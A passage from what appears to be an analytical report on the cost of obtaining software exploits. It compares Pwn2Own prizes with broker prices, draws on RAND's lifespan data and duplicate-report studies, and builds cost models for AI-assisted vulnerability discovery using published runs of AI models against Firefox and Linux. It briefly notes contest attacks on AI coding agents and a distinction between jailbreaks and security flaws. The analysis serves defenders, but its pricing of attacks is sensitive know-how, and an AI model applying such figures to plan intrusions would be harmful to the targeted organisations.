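| Chrome on a computer, full chain | $250,000 (Google, paid in 2025) | $1.5 million | 6 times |
| VMware ESXi, escape to the host | $200,000 (won) | $500,000 | 2.5 times |
| Microsoft Exchange, remote code execution | $200,000 (won) | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
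| Microsoft SharePoint, remote code execution | $100,000 (won) | $250,000 | 2.5 times |
| Linux, privilege escalation | $20,000 (won) | $100,000 | 5 times |
| Windows, privilege escalation | $30,000 (won) | $100,000 | 3.3 times |

Broker prices range from a quarter more than contest prizes to about twelve times as much, so no standard multiplier can convert one into the other. Demand probably explains some of the variation. Police forces and intelligence services want access to particular people's phones, which raises brokers' prices for phone exploits without affecting a contest's budget. Apple's rewards are much closer to Crowdfense's prices than the contest's prizes are, which suggests that the large gap for phones comes partly from the contest's limited budget.

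The Exchange result is the most informative for a company that runs an Exchange server. Orange Tsai won again, earning $200,000 for combining three flaws to take full control of the machine. Crowdfense offers only $50,000 more for a comparable exploit. Both amounts could be far above what the exploit cost to produce, but they make it hard to argue that an attack on Exchange necessarily costs millions.

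### Prizes for AI infrastructure

Pwn2Own added an AI category in Berlin in 2025, and seven of that contest's 28 zero-days came from the new category (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). By 2026 the targets included several kinds of software that companies use to train and run AI models. All the payments in the table are from Berlin in May 2026, except the one for Dynamo, which is from Ireland in October.

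| Target | Purpose | Highest payment | Other payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Gives containers access to graphics processors | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to different AI models | $40,000 | $17,750 and $8,000 |
| LM Studio | Runs models on the user's own computer | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Dynamo | Runs models across many servers | $40,000 | – |
| Ollama | Runs models on the user's own computer | $28,000 | – |
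| Chroma | Stores documents for AI systems to search | $20,000 | – |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Converts models between training formats | $20,000 | $10,000, $10,000 and $2,500 |

The container toolkit matters most to anyone who shares AI hardware between users. A container isolates a program but lets it use the host's operating system, so it is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine. One researcher exploited the toolkit with a single flaw and won $50,000, a quarter of the prize for ESXi. The organisers set both amounts before the contest, so the ratio reflects their judgement. But a second team also succeeded, for $25,000, which suggests that the work was feasible at such prices. A third team tried and failed.

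Repeated wins are better evidence of attacker cost than any single prize. Four entrants exploited Megatron Bridge and three exploited LiteLLM, though some used flaws that were already known or that an earlier entrant had used. Several capable teams evidently thought a prize of $40,000 or less, plus the publicity, was worth the effort, so a company would need a very good reason to estimate the cost of breaking these products at $500,000.

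An attempt on Oracle's Autonomous AI Database failed in Berlin in May. In October, Ikotas Labs broke it in Ireland with a chain of seven zero-days, so the failure in May had not shown that the database was secure.

Contestants also attacked coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code on a developer's computer. Four entrants in Berlin exploited OpenAI's Codex for prizes of $10,000 to $40,000. Three exploited Anthropic's Claude Code for $20,000 each, all with flaws that someone had already found. Coding agents often have access to a company's source code and passwords, and attacking them may cost an intruder less than attacking the company's servers.

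### What AI has done to the signal

Both contests grew in 2026, but the average payment per zero-day fell. In Berlin, the number of zero-days rose from 28 in 2025 to 47, while total prizes rose only from $1,078,750 to $1,298,250, so the average fell from about $38,500 to $27,600. In Ireland, the number of zero-days rose from 73 to 98, and the average fell from about $14,000 to $12,900.

The average payment could have fallen because AI made vulnerabilities cheaper to find, but the contest's rules and choice of targets could also explain the drop. When entrants break the same product more often, more of them receive a reduced payment. The organisers also choose new targets each year, and a contest with more $40,000 targets and fewer $200,000 ones will have a lower average payment even if every product is as hard to attack as before.

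Several programmes changed their terms, for different reasons. Apple said it was raising its top awards because new protections had made working exploits harder and slower to develop. This is a claim about production cost, though it comes from a company that sells phones partly on their security. Apple also reduced some rewards for types of attack it rarely sees. Those cuts reflect what Apple wants to learn, and the attacks may be as difficult as ever.

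Google restructured its Android and Chrome rewards in 2026. Pesoli and colleagues say the new terms focus rewards and bonuses on high-value categories in response to AI. They see this as a normal reaction by a software maker that expects the number and quality of reports to change. It may mean that Google expects AI to find plenty of simple flaws and still needs to pay people well for difficult ones. If so, a single programme could lower its rewards for routine flaws while raising them for full exploit chains.

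At the end of January 2026, curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, stopped paying bounties. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the incentive to send in poor reports, many of them produced with AI. Ending the bounties did not change how much work it took to find a real flaw in curl.

After what Childs called an "overwhelming" number of registrations for Berlin, Pwn2Own's organisers capped the Irish contest at 80 entries. They also required entrants to have earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, with up to ten places for newcomers. These limits made an unclaimed prize slightly weaker evidence of attacker cost, because some people with a working exploit may not have been allowed to enter.

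Pesoli and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Their accounting can be adapted to show what this does to a bounty. A maker's cost for each genuine flaw, before the cost of fixing it, is

C = R + hw/π

where R is the reward, h the hours that staff spend checking each report, w their hourly cost and π the share of reports that are genuine. Suppose the reward is $5,000, each report takes three hours to check at $100 an hour, and one in five is genuine. Each genuine flaw then costs the maker $5,000 + $1,500 = $6,500. If AI-written reports reduce the genuine share to one in twenty, the cost rises to $5,000 + $6,000 = $11,000. To get back to $6,500, the maker would have to cut the reward to $500.

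In this example, finding a flaw takes exactly as much work as before, though an outsider who saw only the 90% cut might conclude that flaws had become ten times cheaper to find. A maker that can fix only 50 flaws a month has a similar reason to cut rewards or pause its programme, since further reports would only add to the queue. Attackers can still use the unfixed flaws, so the product could become easier to attack while its bounty falls.

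A maker may instead cut a reward because discovery has become cheaper and it believes finders will accept less. Finders' response to the cut is better evidence of their costs than the maker's explanation. If a maker cuts a reward from $10,000 to $5,000 and equally good reports keep arriving at the same rate, at least some finders can probably produce them for less than $5,000. If the good reports stop, the finders may have gone to other programmes or buyers, so the cut reveals little about their costs.

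### AI developers' own bounties

AI developers pay for two very different kinds of report. Some are about ordinary security flaws in their websites, servers and applications. Others are about misuse of a model, such as a jailbreak, which gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Pwn2Own's rules for coding agents make the same distinction by excluding jailbreaks and any output that does not cross a security boundary.

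Only bounties for security flaws, not those for jailbreaks, are relevant to the cost of breaking in. Someone who finds a jailbreak may get harmful instructions out of a model but is no closer to copying its weights. A $20,000 jailbreak reward therefore doesn't indicate the price of a route into the servers that hold the weights.

In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum reward for exceptional security findings from $20,000 to $100,000. The same year, Google moved its AI rewards from its programme for abuse of its services to a dedicated one. In 2024 Google received about 150 reports of AI flaws and paid $55,000 for them, or less than $400 per report. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, it paid over $400,000 for more than 70 reports, roughly fifteen times as much per report. The increase is more likely to have come from inviting skilled researchers to concentrate on Google's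 AI products for a few days than from those products becoming fifteen times harder to attack.

OpenAI's $100,000 bounty is also a poor estimate of the cost of stealing a model. Bounty rules generally require researchers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, so a researcher would be paid for finding one flaw, not for getting past all the other defenses to the weights. Anyone willing to complete the theft would compare the bounty with the value of the model.

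## Allowing for how long exploits last and who else finds them

Broker offers, bounties and contest prizes are for exploits that work at the time of the deal. An attacker who needs access for a year may have to buy more than once, because the product's maker can fix the flaw at any time. If someone else finds the same flaw, the fix may come sooner or a second attacker may gain the same access. The cost of access therefore depends on the price, how long exploits last and how often others find the same flaws.

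### RAND's study of a private stockpile

Most research on exploit lifespan relies on flaws that are already public, which leaves out the ones that are still secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied both kinds, using the 2002 to 2016 records of a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits for products from 64 vendors, including 55 for Microsoft products and 39 for Linux. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to include. Ablon and Bogart believed the collection was similar to what a sophisticated state might hold.

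They called an exploit alive if the flaws it relied on were still unknown to the public, and dead if anyone had disclosed even one of them. A casual mention on a mailing list counted as disclosure, even if the writer had not realised the bug was a security problem. Many of the exploits did not fit clearly into either group.

| Status in March 2016 | Exploits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Living | 66 | Publicly unknown, in a product that its maker still maintains |
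| Immortal | 13 | Publicly unknown, in a product that will get no more fixes |
| Security patch | 69 | Someone else found the flaw, and a public advisory or fix followed |
| Publicly shared | 6 | Someone else mentioned the flaw in public, without an advisory |
| Killed by BUSBY | 8 | BUSBY disclosed the flaw itself |
| Code refactor | 21 | The maker removed the flaw while rewriting code, apparently without noticing it |
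| Uncertain | 24 | BUSBY was still checking |

Some of the exploits counted as living may have been dead, since makers sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. Other governments may have known about some of these flaws and kept them secret.

Ablon and Bogart estimated lifespan from 127 exploits with a known discovery date that were either still living or had died because of someone else's disclosure. Only 63 had died, and averaging their ages would have left out the longest-lived exploits, so Ablon and Bogart used the statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They estimated a mean lifespan of 6.9 years after discovery, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. The median was about five years. A quarter of exploits died within 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

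The mean depends heavily on extrapolation, because only three exploits remained under observation after nine years. Ablon and Bogart assumed that an exploit's risk of death stayed constant, which fitted their data reasonably well. They found no type of product whose exploits reliably lasted longer. They estimated 8.6 years for Linux exploits and 6.4 for Windows exploits, but the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the difference could easily be chance.

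For a buyer whose target keeps its software up to date, 6.9 years is probably too long an estimate. It leaves out 21 exploits that stopped working on current versions because makers rewrote the code. BUSBY lost 75 exploits to other people's disclosures, so counting the rewrites would raise the loss rate by roughly 28% and cut the mean to about 5.4 years. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that rewrites caused most of their losses. If so, the mean would be less than half as long, under 3.5 years.

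BUSBY had also bought nine exploits from outsiders, and none survived. Code rewrites eliminated two, and the other seven died at an average age of about 1.4 years. The sample is tiny, but these purchases are the closest match in the data to what a broker's customer gets.

### What the 5.7% figure measures

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often other people found and disclosed BUSBY's flaws. They imagined an organisation that checks its stockpile at regular intervals and discards dead exploits. The median share that had died since the last check was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. If the organisation never discarded any, about 40% of the collection would be dead after 14 years, or 36% excluding the eight flaws that BUSBY disclosed itself.

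CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* reported the 5.76% figure as the yearly chance that someone else would find and disclose a hoarded zero-day. That figure is misleading for anyone who has just acquired a new exploit. The stockpile used to calculate it included immortal exploits, exploits of uncertain status and exploits that rewrites had already disabled. Only about two-thirds of the stockpile was living in a typical year. It also included many older exploits that had survived the first year after discovery, when losses were heaviest.

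Other figures in the same study give much higher losses:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the whole stockpile that died in the median year | 5.76% |
| Chance of death within a year, if the risk is constant and the mean lifespan is 6.9 years | 13.5% |
| Estimated share of exploits that died in the first year after discovery | 21% |

Someone buying a recently discovered exploit should expect a risk closer to 13.5% or 21% than to 5.76%.

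The 90-day figure is even less suitable as a forecast. A steady loss of 5.76% a year would mean about 1.5% in 90 days, but the reported figure is 0.87%. It is lower because it is a median, and in many short periods no exploits die. With a check every 30 days, the median was zero even though exploits were still dying.

### Duplicate reports in public records

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied collisions differently, by counting the flaws that at least two parties had reported. When someone reports a flaw, the software's maker opens a record of it. If another person reports the same flaw before the fix comes out, the maker often marks the second report as a duplicate. The study included only flaws that the makers considered serious, and excluded most of those that appeared only in test versions.

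| Software | Period | Flaws | With at least one duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL rate is unreliable because it comes from only two duplicates and the project's records are incomplete. For example, Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta.

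For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of duplicates came within a month of the first report. After three months, the duplicate rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, or 11 and 23 times Ablon and Bogart's 90-day figure.

Herr and colleagues describe their results as yearly rates, but they did not observe each flaw for a year. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count effectively stops. One person connected with OpenSSL suggested that an open-source project might release a fix within seven days. If the flaws had stayed secret for a full year, more people might have found them.

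In 2005, Ozment used a similar method on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, counting the flaws for which the company credited more than one finder. Herr and colleagues give the resulting rate as just under 8% in one passage and 6.84% in another. Ozment warned that this rate could be too high, because some of the credited finders might have worked together, or too low, because a second finder had only a short time to receive credit.

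Ozment was responding to Eric Rescorla's argument that finding and fixing flaws did little good in the long run. If a product has so many flaws that attackers rarely find the same ones as defenders, each fix takes little away from attackers. Frequent overlap between their finds suggests that fixes do remove flaws attackers could have used. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard flaws are to find in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. It concludes that finding and fixing flaws does make it harder for attackers to find others.

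### Disputes over both studies

Estimates of the duplicate rate for Chrome bugs changed several times in 2017. In the original version of their paper, published that July, Herr and colleagues counted 468 duplicates among 3,397 records, or 13.8%. According to a post on the security researcher Dave Aitel's blog, *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), most of these were false because Google's automated testing system had often reported the same bug repeatedly. By the post's estimate, only about 45 were genuine, or 1.3% of the records.

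In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier admitted that many of the duplicates were machine-generated or came from one person reporting a flaw several times. Herr, Ablon and colleagues gave a Chrome rate of 6.2% in their slides at the Black Hat security conference. After checking the records by hand, Herr and colleagues settled on 10.8% in October.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a collision. The blog post excluded a case in which a Google employee and Google's testing system had found the same bug. Herr and colleagues excluded repeat finds by the testing system alone but counted flaws that both the system and an outsider had found. Counting these makes sense for estimating how long an exploit will last, because the exploit stops working once Google fixes the flaw, whether a person or a machine found it. They are weaker evidence of how many attackers might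 share the exploit, because one of the finders is Google, which won't attack its own users.

The abstract of the July version, by Herr and colleagues, suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. This estimate relied on a guess about how many flaws the National Security Agency held, and nobody outside the government knew whether those flaws resembled the ones in public records. Herr and Schneier later withdrew this claim too, and called the calculation a thought experiment at best.

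Risk Based Security, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, criticized RAND's study in an article now on Flashpoint's website, objecting that nobody could check results from a secret dataset. It also pointed out that Ablon and Bogart probably did not know when the second finder had discovered each flaw. They knew when each flaw became public, but a rival could have been using it for months or years before that.

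Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, pointed out that critics of government stockpiles worry mainly about foreign intelligence services finding the same flaws, and those services don't publish their discoveries. The overlap between two secret stockpiles could be higher than RAND's rate if their owners look for the same kinds of flaw, or lower if they are interested in different products. Ablon expressed the same reservation to CyberScoop. RAND's data also did not cover theft, as Clary noted, and Operation Zero later got Trenchant's tools that way.

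### Why the rates differ

The two studies looked for second finders over different periods. Herr and colleagues counted from the first report to the maker until the fix came out. Ablon and Bogart counted from when BUSBY secretly found the flaw, a period that could last a decade. They could also count a collision only if the second finder made the flaw public, whereas Herr and colleagues could count private reports to the maker.

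The flaws were probably different as well. BUSBY kept those it could turn into working exploits, and some private developers deliberately search the most complicated parts of a program, where automated tools do poorly. Public records contain many flaws that such tools can find, and bounties attract many people to the same products. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category. If a state's stockpiled flaws are harder to find than most serious flaws in Chrome or Android, fewer people will find them.

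Even so, much of the gap comes from using the 5.76% figure. An estimated 21% of BUSBY's exploits died in their first year, which is close to the Android rate and almost twice the Chrome rate. The two studies measured different events, so this similarity may be partly a coincidence, but they do not support the idea that new, privately held exploits are several times safer than publicly reported flaws.

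### A simple model of replacement cost

Suppose an attacker pays P for an exploit and wants access for T years. If exploits die at an average rate of λ per year, the attacker can expect to lose λT of them in that time. Replacing each one at the original price gives an expected total of

C = P + PλT = P(1 + λT)

The loss rate is one divided by the mean lifespan, so RAND's 6.9 years gives λ = 0.145 per year. The table uses Crowdfense's $500,000 offer for a hypervisor escape as P. The six-month lifespan is an assumption, included to show the effect of a very large drop in lifespan.

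| Mean lifespan | λ | Chance that an exploit lasts a year | Cost of one month's access | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (RAND's estimate) | 0.145 | 87% | $506,000 | $572,500 | $717,500 |
| 1.4 years (BUSBY's purchases that died) | 0.7 | 50% | $529,000 | $850,000 | $1.55 million |
| Six months (assumed) | 2 | 14% | $583,000 | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |

With RAND's estimate of lifespan, a year of access costs only about 15% more than the exploit. With a six-month lifespan, it costs three times the purchase price. An attacker who needs just a month, perhaps to copy some files, pays at most 17% extra in any of these cases. Short lifespans are therefore a much bigger problem for a spy who wants to read someone's messages for years than for a thief who needs to get in once.

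The model has a constant risk of loss that does not depend on how the attacker uses the exploit. In practice, each use gives a victim another chance to notice it. None of the developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart thought a customer's operation had exposed one of their exploits, but they rarely learned what customers did with the exploits.

It also assumes that the buyer bears the whole loss. Terms like Hacking Team's instalments reduce the buyer's expected cost, although a seller who expects frequent losses will probably charge more.

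The most doubtful assumption is that a replacement is always available immediately. If finding one takes g years and exploits last L years on average, the attacker has access for a fraction L/(L + g) of the time. With a six-month wait, this is 93% for a mean lifespan of 6.9 years and 50% for a mean lifespan of six months, even if the attacker spends millions.

Keeping a spare exploit shortens these gaps but doubles the expected cost, to 2P(1 + λT). The spare helps only if the two exploits are unlikely to stop working at the same time. Discoveries often cluster, because researchers who hear about one flaw tend to search the surrounding code for more. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used flaws in the handling of fonts. When researchers learned this, so many of them looked for similar flaws that they almost eliminated the type, and an agency with two font exploits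 could easily have lost both.

BUSBY had 24 exploits for flaws very close in the code to ones that other people had disclosed. By March 2016, 13 of these exploits were dead and nine were still alive. Some exploits therefore survived a nearby discovery, but keeping two exploits for the same part of a program was clearly riskier than it is in the model.

### Whether the old figures still apply

BUSBY's records end in March 2016, long before AI systems could find serious flaws by themselves. In DeSombre Bernsen's 2025 interviews for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, some people in the trade said collisions were becoming more common. They were in a position to notice, but their impressions aren't enough to estimate a new value for λ.

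d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, argues that AI has changed the product itself. She writes for Margin Research, a small security firm in New York, and defines a half-day as an exploit for a flaw that the maker does not know about, in a product that AI systems are searching heavily. It is technically still a zero-day, but a buyer has to assume that it will die sooner. According to d'Antoine, many of the best exploit developers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models to do what they used to do separately. They naturally train the models on the most popular software, which is also what governments most want to break into.

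If she is right, AI weakens one explanation for RAND's low collision rate, which is that private developers and public bug hunters find different flaws because they use different methods. A model that has learned from the private developers might find the same flaws they do. d'Antoine also expects more buyers to discover that a rival has the same exploit. Searching for flaws with another company's AI model adds the risk that the company will learn what its customer has found.

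d'Antoine gives no measured lifespan for half-days. She does point to a steep rise over the past year in the number of published vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications. That shows that people are finding and reporting more flaws, but how quickly private exploits die depends on whether the new reports concern the same flaws.

Mozilla made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026. The chance that they disabled any given secret exploit depends on how many flaws Firefox contained, which nobody knows. If it contained 2,000, each equally likely to be fixed, someone with an exploit based on one of them would have had a 21% chance of losing it that month. If there were 20,000, the chance would have been 2%. Experts have disagreed for years about whether flaws are scarce or plentiful. Flaws that are easy to find are also more likely both to be known to attackers and to be fixed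 by Mozilla, which would make the risk higher than this calculation suggests.

The duplicates among the Claude Code, LiteLLM and Megatron Bridge entries at Pwn2Own Berlin are more direct evidence of collisions. All three successful Claude Code entries used known flaws. If each entry had an independent 12.7% chance of a collision, the overall rate in Herr and colleagues' data, all three would collide in only about one contest in 500. But the three results may not be independent, because the teams could have used the same flaw.

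These results are good evidence that exploits for new and popular AI software are hard to keep exclusive. They are less informative about phones and hypervisors, which expert teams have searched for many years. They also don't show how much AI contributed, since contestants would submit duplicates for a new product with obvious flaws and a cash prize even if they all worked by hand.

Even if AI does shorten the lives of exploits, attacks will not necessarily become more expensive. The same tools that help a maker find a flaw can help an attacker find a replacement, so P may fall as λ rises. Suppose the price of a hypervisor escape falls from $500,000 to $100,000 while the mean lifespan falls from 6.9 years to six months. A spy who needs three years of access would then pay $700,000, about the same as before, but a thief who needs only one month would pay about $117,000 instead of $506,000.

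### Flaws that remain useful after a fix

RAND measures an exploit's lifespan only until the flaw becomes public, but exploits such as Coruna's "cassowary" remain useful afterward as n-days. Ablon and Bogart cite research that found nearly a million machines still infected with the Conficker worm six years after the software's maker fixed the flaw it used.

Some exploits can outlast the maker's support for a product. BUSBY's 13 immortal exploits were for software that would never receive another fix, and the 21 that stopped working because of rewrites could still work against older versions. Industrial control systems often run such versions because updating them would interrupt production. d'Antoine counts some public flaws as "historic half-days" because they still give the attacker the same access. Using them is riskier, though, because defenders know what to look for.

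The replacement model can include slow patching by adding the target's delay to the exploit's secret lifespan. With a six-month mean lifespan and a target that installs fixes immediately, λ is 2 and a year of access costs 3P. If the target takes another three months to install each fix, the exploit lasts nine months on average, so λ falls to 1.33 and the cost to about 2.3P. With a one-year delay, the cost is about 1.7P.

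Slow patching also lets in attackers who could never have afforded the zero-day. Suppose people disclose six serious flaws a year in a product, a working n-day exploit is available for each as soon as the fix comes out, and a company takes 14 days to install each fix. If the periods do not overlap, the company is exposed for 84 days a year, or 23% of the time. If AI raises the number of disclosures to 24 and the company doesn't patch faster, it is exposed for 336 days. During those days the relevant price is that of an n-day exploit. Pavlovskaia and Belousov found sellers asking as little as $500 for an exploit for a recently disclosed Windows flaw.

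## Checking prices against the cost of making an exploit

An analyst can estimate what an exploit costs to make without knowing what any buyer paid. For decades, almost all of that cost was labour. AI models now do much of the searching for vulnerabilities, and their developers have published what some of that work cost.

### Pricing the labour

Ablon and Bogart also found that BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to write an exploit. They counted from when somebody had found an exploitable flaw, so the figure leaves out the time spent searching. It also leaves out flaws that BUSBY tried and failed to exploit, because the records consisted of finished exploits. Infowarrior's *Rand*, a mailing-list post that reproduces the study's main findings, lists further costs, such as testing the exploit and updating it when the product's code changes.

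The estimate of six to eighteen months in DeSombre Bernsen's study covers all the work of creating an exploit for a widely used product, including finding a flaw. It comes from three people she interviewed in January 2025: a former official of the White House's cyber office, a co-founder of a vulnerability research company, and her husband, who managed a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. All three knew the trade, but their estimate is a judgement, not a measurement like RAND's. It also applies to products that had gained many defences since BUSBY's records ended in 2016.

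To turn these times into money, an analyst needs an hourly cost. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour, including benefits and overheads. That is $200,000 to $500,000 over a 2,000-hour year. The table treats RAND's 22 days as eight-hour working days.

| Work | Hours | At $100 an hour | At $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit for a flaw already found (RAND median) | 176 | $17,600 | $44,000 |
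| Whole job, six months | 1,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Whole job, eighteen months | 3,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |

Toropov's price of $39,000 to $45,000 for a non-exclusive Flash exploit is close to the top of RAND's range. That may be a coincidence, since he also had to find the flaws and probably sold each exploit several times. Crowdfense's current prices for single steps fit the longer estimate. Its $100,000 for Windows privilege escalation is at the bottom of that estimate's range, and its $500,000 for a hypervisor escape is well inside it.

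An iPhone chain needs several exploits. If it needs four, the labour costs $400,000 to $3 million, and Crowdfense's price of $5 million to $7 million is 1.7 to 17.5 times that. The estimate of six to eighteen months may not allow for failed projects. If it doesn't, and half of all projects fail, the labour cost doubles to between $800,000 and $6 million. At the upper end, a team that sold its chain for $5 million would lose money.

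Firms also have to pay salaries between sales, and DeSombre Bernsen found that some depend on one or two large sales a year. A firm with four developers who each cost $300,000 a year has to earn $600,000 per exploit to cover them if it sells two a year, and $1.2 million if it sells one.

Ablon and Bogart did not think that labour determined prices. Their explanation, quoted by the blogger blkstone (2017) in *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, was that the buyer often decides what to buy and how much to pay, however long the seller spent on the exploit.

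### An equation for AI-assisted discovery

When an AI model does the searching, computing replaces much of the labour, but people may still have to check the results. Pesoli and colleagues split the work into stages. The first is to generate candidates, which are a model's unconfirmed suspicions that a flaw exists. In slightly simplified notation, this costs

G = q(T₁r₁ + T₂r₂) + K

where q is the number of times the model runs, T₁ and T₂ are the amounts of text it reads and writes in each run, r₁ and r₂ are the prices of that text, and K covers other expenses such as test machines. AI companies measure text in tokens, which are short fragments of words.

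Somebody then has to check the candidates. If there are N of them and each takes h hours at an hourly cost of w, validation costs V = Nhw. With π as the share that are genuine vulnerabilities,

cost per validated finding = (G + V) ÷ Nπ.

A genuine vulnerability may still be useless to an attacker. Proving what it can do adds a cost I, and only a share e of the vulnerabilities will turn out to be exploitable:

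cost per exploitable finding = (G + V + I) ÷ Nπe.

As an example, take a model that charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which were Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.6. If each run reads two million tokens and writes 100,000, it costs $12.50. A thousand runs cost $12,500, and test machines bring G to $15,000. The runs produce 100 candidates, and a reviewer spends an hour on each at $150, so V is also $15,000. If 20 candidates are genuine,

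($15,000 + $15,000) ÷ 20 = $1,500 per validated finding.

Now let an expert spend a week of 40 hours on each of the 20 to see whether it is exploitable, which costs $120,000. If five are,

($30,000 + $120,000) ÷ 5 = $30,000 per exploitable finding.

The second figure is twenty times the first, and most of it is human labour. If a model could do the expert's work for $1,000 per flaw, the cost would fall to $10,000. To know how AI has changed the cost of an attack, we therefore need to know how well it can write exploits as well as how cheaply it can find flaws.

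### Firefox and Claude Mythos Preview

The best public evidence on both comes from Firefox. Early in 2026, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 search nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files over two weeks and sent Mozilla 112 reports. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Pesoli and colleagues divide 22 by 112 to get π = 19.6%. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), all 112 reports described real bugs, so the other 90 were mostly bugs that did not matter for security rather than false alarms. A standard testing tool can confirm this kind of memory error automatically, which makes validation cheap, but it can't confirm logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

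Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit the flaws its search had found. Two attempts succeeded, which works out to about $2,000 per working exploit. Both exploits worked only in a test version of the browser without its sandbox. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search, but it concluded that finding a flaw was about ten times cheaper than exploiting it.

That ratio was soon out of date. In April, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from Opus 4.6. They did not report the cost. Even if the newer model had cost ten times as much to run ($40,000 in total), each exploit would have cost about $220. These exploits also did not escape the sandbox, so none would have given an attacker control of a user's computer.

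Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a larger search, in which Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The rest of April's 423 security fixes came from other searches and outside reports. A typical month in 2025 had 20 to 30 fixes. More than 100 people contributed code, but Mozilla does not give the cost of the search or the fixes.

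Mozilla rates a bug by how the program crashes and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. It doesn't build an exploit to check, so its count of 180 high-severity bugs is not a count of working exploits. Mozilla says one such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. Many of the sandbox escapes would also need another exploit first, because Mozilla let the model start inside a browser process that an attacker was assumed to control already.

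The costs that Anthropic has published are for several different jobs:

| Job | Model | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search OpenBSD, 1,000 runs | Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings, the worst of which could crash a machine remotely |
| Search FFmpeg, a video library, several hundred runs | Mythos Preview | About $10,000 | Several important vulnerabilities |
| Exploit Firefox flaws already found | Opus 4.6 | About $4,000 | Two exploits, with the sandbox removed |
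| Exploit a public Linux flaw | Mythos Preview | Under $1,000 | Full rights on a machine already entered |
| Exploit two public Linux flaws together | Mythos Preview | Under $2,000 | Full rights on a machine already entered |

Crowdfense's price for Linux privilege escalation is $100,000, which is 50 to 100 times what the Linux exploits cost to make. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Crowdfense buys zero-days and these flaws had been public for more than a year. The exploits also needed a setting that is disabled on most well-protected machines. Anthropic chose these two examples from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded, so counting the failures would at most roughly double the cost.

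Mythos Preview also wrote nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combined several flaws, most of which were still unfixed or had only just received a fix. Anthropic gave no cost for those either, so the figures here are guesses. At the OpenBSD search's rate of up to $20 a run, 3,000 runs would cost $60,000. If they led to ten exploits that cost another $2,000 each to write, the total would be $80,000, or $8,000 per exploit. An attacker who got only one exploit from the same search would have spent $62,000. Both amounts are below Crowdfense's price, but neither includes pay for the people who set up the search and test the results.

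In April, few attackers could have done this at any price, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. The cost to break depends more on how soon models that anyone can use match Mythos Preview.

### Xint's test of a single flaw

The security firm Xint, one of the winners at Pwn2Own in October, measured the cost of finding one serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best generally available AI model once ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding the flaw. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

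Xint pointed the models at a flaw it already knew existed. Xint says the flaw was not in their training data, so they could not have remembered it. But someone searching for a new flaw does not know where to look or whether there is anything to find. For this reason, Pesoli and colleagues argue that rediscovering a known flaw does not measure discovery. They would measure how long a system takes to reach its first useful finding without a hint.

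The difference in cost could be large. If an attacker had to run the same $4.24 search on 1,000 parts of V8, the searches would cost $4,240. If 5% of them raised a false alarm, an expert charging $150 an hour and spending an hour on each of the 50 reports would add $7,500. Finding the flaw would then cost $11,740, and the attacker would still need to write an exploit and get past Chrome's sandbox.

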